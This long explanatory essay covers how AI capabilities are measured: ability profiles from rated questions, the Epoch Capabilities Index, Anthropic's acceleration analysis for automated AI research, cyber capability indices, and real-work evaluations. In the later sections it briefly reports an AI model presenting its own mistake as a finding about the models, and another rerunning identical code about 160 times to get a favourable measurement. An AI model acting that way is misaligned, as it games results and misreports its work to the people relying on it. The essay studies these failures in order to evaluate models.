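This is decent evidence that the rubrics are clear, but all five raters co-wrote the study. High agreement also doesn't prove that the levels are correct, and Zhou and colleagues accept that no true level exists to compare them with. Another worry is that GPT-4o, which did the rating, was also one of the models under test and turned out to be the most predictable. However, it was also the most predictable on familiar tasks under rival methods that didn't use its ratings, so the double role is probably not the reason.

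### Reading an ability off a curve

Once the questions have ratings, the researchers can estimate a model's ability on each scale:

1. Run the model on all the questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Choose one scale. At each level of it, keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a failure probably comes from the demand in question.
3. Work out the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve through the results.
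4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. That level is the model's ability on the scale.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand, a the ability, and k how steeply success falls as questions get harder. When demand equals ability, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

For Llama 3.1 405B and knowledge of natural sciences, the second step left 3,785 questions, and the ability came out at 4.3. This means the model has an even chance of answering a question at level 4.3 correctly, with better odds at level 3 and worse odds at level 5, so it may still fail some questions at level 4 or below. A developer who needs reliable success would have to choose a threshold higher than 50% and read the corresponding level from the curve.

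The 4.3 has an advantage over an average because it doesn't depend on how many questions the test has at each level. The model's accuracy on those questions was 62%. If someone copied the 699 questions at level 5 into the test 500 times, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the 4.3.

This also applies to the invented models. Suppose that every question in their test was at level 3 and that k is 1. Model A's 90% on knowledge questions then corresponds to an ability of 5.2, and its 50% on reasoning to an ability of 3.0. Model B has the opposite profile. Now the tester replaces the reasoning questions with level 4 ones but keeps the mix at half and half. Model A's success on them falls from 50% to 27%, and model B's from 90% to 77%. The overall scores are now 58% and 63%, so the models no longer tie. Someone who knew the abilities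 and the new level could have calculated these scores in advance.

In the real data, some scales have few questions at the top or bottom, and no questions at level 0 remain after the second step. When comparing models, the researchers also add an artificial point to each curve, with no success at level 20, and give it half of the total weight. This assumption is reasonable, since every model must fail eventually, but it partly determines any ability above 5.

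### What the profiles showed

Zhou and colleagues built profiles for 15 models, all now old. Six were OpenAI models, from the early Babbage-002 to the reasoning model o1. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The other four were small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Average accuracy on the whole set ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

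Larger models had higher levels of knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering were stronger in logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also in picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds is based on only about 300 questions. A developer could use such a profile to see where a new model has improved, whereas a rise in average accuracy could come from improvement on any of the 18 demands.

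The ratings also show what the benchmarks measure, whether or not a model has taken them. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also required a good deal of almost everything else the ratings cover. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly separate a strong model from a middling one. In a later note, the same researchers, writing as the ADeLe Team (2026), compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what they do measure. SciBench had the best match, with two abilities both claimed and measured out of five that were either claimed or measured. Nine of the 14 had no match at all. By the team's standard, then, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular.

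Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of a study the company helped conduct, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on another because the second demands much more. This gap helps explain why researchers disagree about whether AI models can reason.

### Predicting success on new questions

An ability profile is more useful if it tells people something they didn't already know, such as whether a model is likely to fail a particular question. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. Its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this.

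For their main test, they trained a more flexible predictor for each model: a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used the 19 numbers for a question to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two other predictors. One was a random forest that instead used a word embedding, a list of numbers derived from the words of the question. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict the result from the text of the question.

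The table shows two measures, averaged over the 15 models and weighted toward the more accurate ones. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error, shown in brackets, is the typical gap in percentage points between predicted and actual success rates. If a predictor gives a group of questions a 70% chance and the model gets 65% of them right, the gap is 5 points.

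| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.840 (4.3) |
| The whole task | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.788 (7.5) |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 (3.7) | 0.480 (11.4) | 0.692 (12.1) |

On new questions from familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned Llama at telling successes from failures, though their predicted chances of success were more accurate. Once the ratings existed, training a predictor on them took 4 seconds on a laptop chip, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings' advantage grew as the questions became less familiar, and on entirely new benchmarks the word embeddings were slightly worse than guessing. Average accuracy, the usual benchmark score, has an AUROC of 0.5 in every row because it gives every question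 the same chance of success.

The bottom row matters most to a developer, who has to anticipate tasks that nobody has tested. The ratings clearly predict better than the alternatives there, but with a score of 0.747, their predictions are still wrong for many individual questions. The strongest model, o1, also became harder to predict. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. If they are right, the current set would be even less useful for predicting the performance of models in late 2026.

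All of the "new" benchmarks were also text questions with short answers that a program could mark. The researchers had left out tasks with long answers or more than one correct answer, so their result doesn't show that the ratings would predict success in a negotiation or an afternoon of programming.

Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not the percentage of predictions that were correct and was measured on familiar tasks.

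The random forest also makes its predictions from the demand ratings and the model's past results, without using the ability profile, so the experiment doesn't show how well the profile itself predicts results. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn that predictors of this general kind can learn patterns that no ability would produce, such as success on easy and hard questions but failure on those in between. They prefer a method called measurement layouts, in which the researcher specifies in advance how abilities and demands combine to produce a result, and a computer then infers the abilities from the results. Predictions therefore depend on the profile, but someone has to design each layout by hand.

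### Who chooses the abilities

Zhou and colleagues chose the 18 scales themselves, starting from an existing list of 14 abilities. They dropped the abilities that don't apply to text, split some of the others and added the knowledge scales. A different team would have made a different list. The ADeLe Team mentions that the OECD released its own scales in June 2025 and that Google DeepMind published its own taxonomy in March 2026. The OECD asked experts to assign levels to AI systems, while Zhou and colleagues calculated the levels from test results.

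The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of scales matters less than one might think, provided that researchers then check which ones predict results. The study partly supports this, since predictors that used only 11 broad scales, or only the six most useful specific ones, did nearly as well as those that used all 18. But this also weakens the case for the full list, because if six scales predict almost as well as 18, good predictions don't prove that a model has 18 separate abilities. Some of the ratings also rise and fall together, especially those for learning and abstraction, which makes it harder to tell which demand caused a failure.

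Researchers can avoid choosing the abilities themselves by using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same models do well. Psychologists have used it on people for a century. When it was applied to language models, one study found three underlying abilities and another found only one. The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement partly to the changing set of models. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so if every model in a study can follow a story equally well, comprehension won't appear as an ability. Results can change when new models are added, whereas a profile from the general scales depends only on the model's own answers. Some researchers go further and combine many benchmarks into a single number.

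Categories of human ability may also fit machines badly. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they reveal little about an AI system, and OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* argues that tests designed for people can't directly measure AI abilities. Meertens and colleagues compare the problem to testing crows and octopuses, which face such different demands that each needs its own tests, though their profiles can be compared afterwards. The scales also assume that what is hard for people is hard for a model, but Zhou and colleagues open their paper with models that solve college mathematics and make mistakes in basic arithmetic.

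The categories seem good enough to be useful, though they work better for some abilities than for others. On most of the scales, models succeeded less often as the demand rose, which suggests that human difficulty is related to machine difficulty. On some scales, including attention, success fell steeply at around level 3 or 4. On knowledge of social sciences it fell much more gradually, so a question's level was less useful for predicting whether a model would answer it correctly.

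The link to human difficulty was also only a rule of thumb, since nobody had tested the world's population. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to base the link on data. The researchers take questions that people have already answered, use a language model to adjust for how those people differ from the world's population, and estimate what share of the world would succeed. The level is the logarithm of that share with the sign reversed. With base 10, a question that one person in a thousand could answer would be at level 3. The method still assumes that the language model's adjustment is accurate, but this is a smaller assumption than the one it replaces.

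*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), by other researchers, draws on the rated questions to study propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The questions are still at version 1.0 on the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. About a third of them come from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. For harder questions, Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the top level into levels 5 to 10, so that old results stay valid.

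### When a capability chart shows only averages

Developers and researchers often plot a model's results on a radar chart, with a spoke for each ability and higher scores farther from the centre. Zhou and colleagues object that the spokes usually show average accuracy on whichever benchmarks were labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge". Burden found the same problem in B-suite, a 2020 set of tests for systems that learn by trial and error. Its makers labelled each task with the capabilities it needed and reported the combined score for each label as a measure of that capability.

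A chart of this kind for model A would show 90% for knowledge and 50% for reasoning. It would be better than a single 70%, and it would be enough for questions of the same difficulty. But the chart would change if the tester chose harder reasoning questions, and its two spokes aren't on the same scale. Tešić and colleagues point out that a system with 30% in one field and 80% in another may not be better at the second, because the questions there may be easier. If a chart doesn't state how hard the questions were, it is safer to treat it as a set of task scores.

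Some profiles avoid this without using the general scales. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability that a model has mastered each of 28 skills, and these estimates show gaps that are not visible in overall accuracy.

The Melting Pot contest was meant to reward AI agents that cooperate well with others, but Tešić and colleagues found that its scores didn't always reflect that ability. Twenty-three teams entered, and the organisers ran the final entries in 51 situations that the teams hadn't seen. When the researchers inferred each entry's cooperative abilities from its results and the demands of each situation, some low-scoring entries had stronger abilities than entries ranked above them. The top entries were more likely to do well in situations that required no cooperation. According to the organisers, the winner had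 used fixed rules written for particular environments.

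## One overall scale for comparing a new model with earlier ones

An ability profile describes one model in detail. A developer with a new model also wants to know how much more capable it is than the previous one, and whether progress is speeding up. A single benchmark can't show this for long, because the best models often score so high within months that their scores no longer distinguish them. This is called saturation. Researchers then switch to harder benchmarks, which may never have been run on the older models.

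In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put old and new benchmarks on one scale. They work at Google DeepMind, which funded the study, and at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. Epoch AI uses the method for a public score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has built a private version.

### Joining benchmarks that share some models

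The method resembles item response theory, which statisticians developed for exams. In this theory each person has an ability, each question (or "item") has a difficulty, and both lie on the same scale. The gap between them determines the chance of a correct answer. The curves that Zhou and colleagues fitted for each of their 18 scales have the same shape. Ho and colleagues assume only one ability, and they treat a whole benchmark as if it were one item:

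score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m should get right.
- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When C_m equals D_b, the score is 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the score rises with capability.
- σ is the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

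A benchmark has a steep slope if its tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can probably do most of the others. A model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 98% if the slope is 4 and 62% if the slope is 0.5.

An invented example shows how the joining works. Model P took only an old benchmark and scored 73%. Model R took only a new one and also scored 73%. Model Q took both, scoring 88% on the old benchmark and 50% on the new one. If both slopes are 1, P is one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and Q is two units above it, so Q is one unit stronger than P. Q is level with the new benchmark's difficulty and R is one unit above it, so R is one unit stronger than Q. R is therefore two units stronger than P, even though they took different benchmarks and got the same score. The formula also predicts the missing results, which are 95% for R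 on the old benchmark and 27% for P on the new one.

Real data has many such gaps. Ho and colleagues had scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairings of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A computer then took a few seconds to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores.

The predictions depend only on the gaps between models and benchmarks, so someone has to choose the scale's starting point and unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. METR, a research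 organisation that tests AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. But because the method uses benchmark averages, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any of the questions. Ho and colleagues would have preferred results for individual questions, but for many benchmarks they could get only the averages.

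### Why easy questions stop helping

Results for individual questions make the effect of saturation easy to calculate. Take the simplest form of item response theory, in which every question has a slope of 1, and give a model 100 questions of equal difficulty. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* defines the information in a question as the chance of a right answer multiplied by the chance of a wrong one, p(1 − p). The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated ability, is then

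SE = 1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

where n is the number of questions.

| | Questions 1 unit below the model | Questions 5 units below the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer (p) | 73% | 99.3% |
| The same for a model 1 unit stronger | 88% | 99.8% |
| Information per question | 0.197 | 0.0066 |
| Standard error with 100 questions | 0.23 | 1.2 |

A model that is one unit stronger gets about 15 more of the harder questions right but only half a question more on the easy ones, a difference nobody could distinguish from luck. The tester would need almost 3,000 easy questions to match the precision of 100 harder ones.

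Even the figure of 1.2 is too favourable. The weaker model has a 51% chance of answering all 100 easy questions correctly, and a perfect score sets no upper limit on its ability. If the answer key is also wrong on two of the 100 questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score 98%, and a gap between 99.3% and 99.8% is not meaningful.

Testers also learn little from questions so hard that a model fails nearly all of them. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them yet. Benchmark builders therefore have to choose between precision and range, as *A benchmark is a sensor* describes. A thousand questions of similar difficulty measure precisely within a narrow range of ability, while a thousand of widely varying difficulty cover a broad range but give noisier results at each level.

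An index with many benchmarks avoids much of this trouble, because some of them should be about the right difficulty for any given model. This works only as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks.

### The public scores in late 2026

By mid-2026 Epoch AI calculated the index from 41 benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the previous high as 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is roughly level with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models lead the index, but that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

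Small gaps between these scores mean little. Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model when new results arrive, so an AI model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Comparisons should therefore use scores from the same fit. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put GPT-6 Astra at 166. A reader who compared that score with Fable 5.2's 174 from another page would see a gap of eight points instead of five.

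In November Epoch AI also changed its statistical method so it could report how likely one model is to be stronger than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A ranked list would place Astra above both without showing that difference in probability.

Some of the index's scores come from developers, who can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It finds it harder to correct for developers training their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

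### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, to look for signs that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a capability threshold, a level that calls for further action, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic had previously tested for this with a set of research tasks, such as making code run faster. Mythos Preview and the models just before it beat the best human results on these tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that a model was below the threshold.

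A measure of overall progress can still rule out the possibility that AI is speeding up model improvement, if it shows that models are not improving faster than before. Faster improvement would need further investigation to find the cause.

The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have taken both the public and the internal tests, so the link between the two sets is thin, and AECI scores can't be compared with public ECI scores. To check for acceleration, Anthropic calculates a slope ratio:

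1. Take the best result for each Anthropic model, and leave out models that didn't beat all the earlier ones.
2. Plot the scores against time and choose a breakpoint, which is one of the three models before the newest.
3. Fit one straight line to the period before the breakpoint and another to the period after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and 2 means that the yearly gain has doubled.

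For Mythos Preview, the ratio of the yearly gain after the breakpoint to the yearly gain before it was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The yearly gain rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points with the break at Claude Opus 4.6.

The higher figure is sensitive to release timing because Mythos Preview is the only new model after that breakpoint, and it came out just two months after Opus 4.6. Suppose a model gains 8 points in two months, a rate of 48 points a year, and the earlier rate was 16. The new rate is three times the earlier one. If the company had announced the same model a month later, the new rate would have been 32, or twice the earlier one.

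Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview was uncertain because most of the available benchmarks were too easy for it. When the company recalculated the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, the results for Mythos Preview varied widely. It also repeated the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks or models. To check whether every new model looks like a turning point when it first appears, Anthropic reran the analysis for each earlier release using only the data available at the time. The company was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks. It used the ones it normally tracks, but a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

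Ho and colleagues had already tested this kind of analysis on simulated data. When progress doubled for all models and the data were moderately noisy, they detected the change within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, they wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. If someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that progress has accelerated, and the test never misses a real acceleration, a positive result should raise their estimate only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a warning that calls for further investigation.

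### Had AI caused the bend?

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but concluded that using AI to do the research had not doubled the pace. It gave four reasons, some stronger than others.

The most direct evidence is that human researchers made the advances behind the gains. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. If this is right, AI help does not explain Mythos Preview's gains. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic gave details of the advances only to its external reviewers.

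Anthropic also points out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before that model existed. Any help from AI must have come from earlier models, and the effect of Mythos Preview would show only in its successors. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but earlier models may still have contributed to it.

The third reason concerns how much research speeds up when researchers become more productive. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It said the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace.

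Both steps of this calculation are open to doubt. The estimates came from an informal Slack poll with 130 replies, and Anthropic warned against relying on such quick reactions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, which is much closer to the threshold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, then on Anthropic's figures a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 1.3 times, and doubling it takes a fortyfold gain. Under the same assumption, Greenblatt's figure implies that doubling it takes a gain of only about 5.6 times.

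Some employees claimed in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and that in some cases the model had carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that this check was biased, because it followed up claims of success but didn't look for contributions that people had missed.

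The company held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". It relied most on its daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its research staff, especially the senior members.

### After Mythos Preview

Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 1 point above the trend that had held through Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above that trend. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, those leads amount to about one month and five months of progress. This pattern would fit a one-off jump, perhaps from training a larger model, but Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show much about what that model had contributed.

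Outsiders then began to interpret the evidence differently from Anthropic. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discussed the models the company had in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

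METR also investigated the pace of progress, with access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. In April, Anthropic had attributed the bend in the trend to people.

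Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

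Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and concludes that Anthropic has probably met both conditions of the threshold in the July version of its policy. The first is that progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. The second is that AI is a plausible cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version of its report. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

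The measured pace alone isn't enough to decide between these views, because a range of 1.3 to 3 includes both a modest increase and a tripling. The result also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Ho and colleagues found that progress across all developers had already sped up by a factor of 1.95 in the spring of 2024, shortly before developers began to release models that reason at length. METR's comparison period began at about the time of that increase. A comparison with the years before 2024 would probably give a much higher ratio, but it would mix the effect of AI research assistants with that of a new training method.

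News reports simplified the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says the company is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The doubling is in index points gained per year, and a point does not correspond to a fixed change in what a model can do. Cotra and Mowshowitz extrapolate the trend to superintelligence or self-improving AI within about a year if the acceleration continues, though both call this extrapolation naive. It assumes that the index will keep measuring correctly at levels for which hardly any benchmarks exist.

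The most recent public result is consistent with METR's. Fable 5.2, which shares its weights with Mythos 5.2, scored above the trend that reasoning models followed before GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point.

### Maths, software and hacking

Models A and B, the invented pair with opposite strengths, would tie on an index that used only their test. Real models also have different strengths. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall than Claude Fable 5.1, 166 to 164, and its mathematics score of 170 was a record. But Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, 167 to 164. A company that chose a programming assistant by overall score would have picked the weaker model for the job.

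Epoch AI calculates these separate scores from the benchmarks in each field. A score of 170 in mathematics means the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. To get a score for a field, a model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks, because results outside that range are not informative enough.

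Ho and colleagues saw similar patterns among developers. Some Claude models scored higher than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. In a related analysis of nearly the same data, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found that most of the variation in benchmark scores came from two factors. The first was general capability, and the second was a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, which Burnham named "Claudiness". *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models and so have no single difficulty.

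The difference between a general index and one for a specific ability matters most when the ability is dangerous. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. A general index gives little indication of such a lead because most of its benchmarks don't test hacking.

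Some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking. Epoch AI attributes the disagreement to the early comparisons. Several used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum. The gap became clear only when researchers published harder benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

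Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on ExploitGym. The test contains 898 flaws, but its makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack it requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a raw score of 50% counts as 77%. Without this correction, a model that had reached the real maximum would still appear to have about a third of the test left to solve.

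Even an index for one field combines different skills. The cyber index mostly measures how well a model exploits known flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and it was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in that skill. Companies that used the model reported far more flaws than before, but they were spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Only one benchmark in the index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is specifically about defence. It tests how well a model can read reports about attackers and write rules for detecting them.

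## Why a capable model can still do a given job badly

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a customer who looked only at the index would expect similar work from them. In November 2026, Epoch AI published results from testing both models and four others on tasks its own staff do. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

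The study grew out of Epoch AI's essay *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks over to AI agents. The agents failed every task he gave them. Ho proposed choosing work that people really do, judging how well AI does it, and repeating the test regularly.

Epoch AI later expanded this into five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as employees do. Staff grade the results by hand, using the standards they apply to each other's work. The score is the share of those standards the work meets, and 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

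*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from and still produced a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the tested models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

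In the November round, Hong found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

A model can meet an average of 82% of the requirements across a set of tasks and still not complete any of them, because a task is complete only when the work meets every requirement. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found the same pattern with AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects with thousands of scattered emails, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New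 benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

Epoch AI's tasks come from one small research organisation, so its 17-point gap doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but finds it weak at software engineering. A chip designer and a research organisation could therefore reasonably choose different models, even if both consulted a test of real work.

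### Mythos Preview as a research assistant

Anthropic saw something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, whose score made the company's capability trend steeper. The system card gives examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. In one, it wrote a tutorial with four factual errors, which the user caught. In another, it ran identical code about 160 times to try to get a favorable measurement by chance.

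The second failure is easy to miss because the final number can look like progress. If repeated measurements of the same code vary with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of 160 will be about 5% better than the average, even though the code hasn't changed. A manager who saw only the best result would think the model had improved the program.

Yet Mythos Preview did well in an outside test of research ability, recovering four of five insights while its predecessor recovered two. The comparison is rough because the test had only five insights. Even if two models each had a 60% chance of recovering any given insight, the newer one would recover at least two more than the older one about one time in six.

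The improvement may be real despite the failures in daily use, because a model can get better at finding ideas without becoming equally careful. A test of this kind has known answers, so the tester can recognise the model's good ideas. In daily research nobody has the answers yet, and the user depends on the model to check its facts and measure fairly.

Finding an idea independently and making it work is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-authored paper the models had never seen. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best effort achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. This result comes from an early version of the test and covers only one technique.

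### When the job needs something nobody tested

A capable model may do a job badly because the job calls for an ability that the benchmarks don't cover. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, gives an example from tax advice. A client, Anna, moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The AI agent correctly answered that either date would qualify.

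But the agent didn't mention that Anna would lose the tax break if the sale closed after about the end of August 2027. Its answer would have received full marks on a benchmark that graded the answer to her question. A good adviser would have mentioned the deadline, because property sales are often delayed.

Most work benchmarks leave out other parts of a job too. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found that all three give the model one fixed set of instructions and grade the result. Employees usually ask what the client wants, show a draft and revise it. The tests also leave out the company policies and strategy that employees have to keep in mind.

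Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, suggests that such gaps are becoming harder to describe. He judges that Fable 5.2 often works at an expert's level but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, and that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the reason. If he is right, customers will find fewer of these gaps by checking facts and more by having someone who knows the job read the work.

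### When the setting gets in the way

A model may also have the ability but lack the tools, information or time to use it. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as product animations and interior designs, which took people 29 hours on average. In the first evaluations the agents had one hour and little of the relevant software. One set-up ran on Linux, where Photoshop doesn't work, so the agents had to use less capable programs. Another used a separate model to produce video, and the agent was marked down when that model rendered text badly.

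The organisers later installed more software and greatly extended the time limit. Even with these changes, Claude Opus 4.5 completed only about 4% of the projects to an acceptable standard. The original setup had been a real obstacle, but the result showed that most of the failures had another cause.

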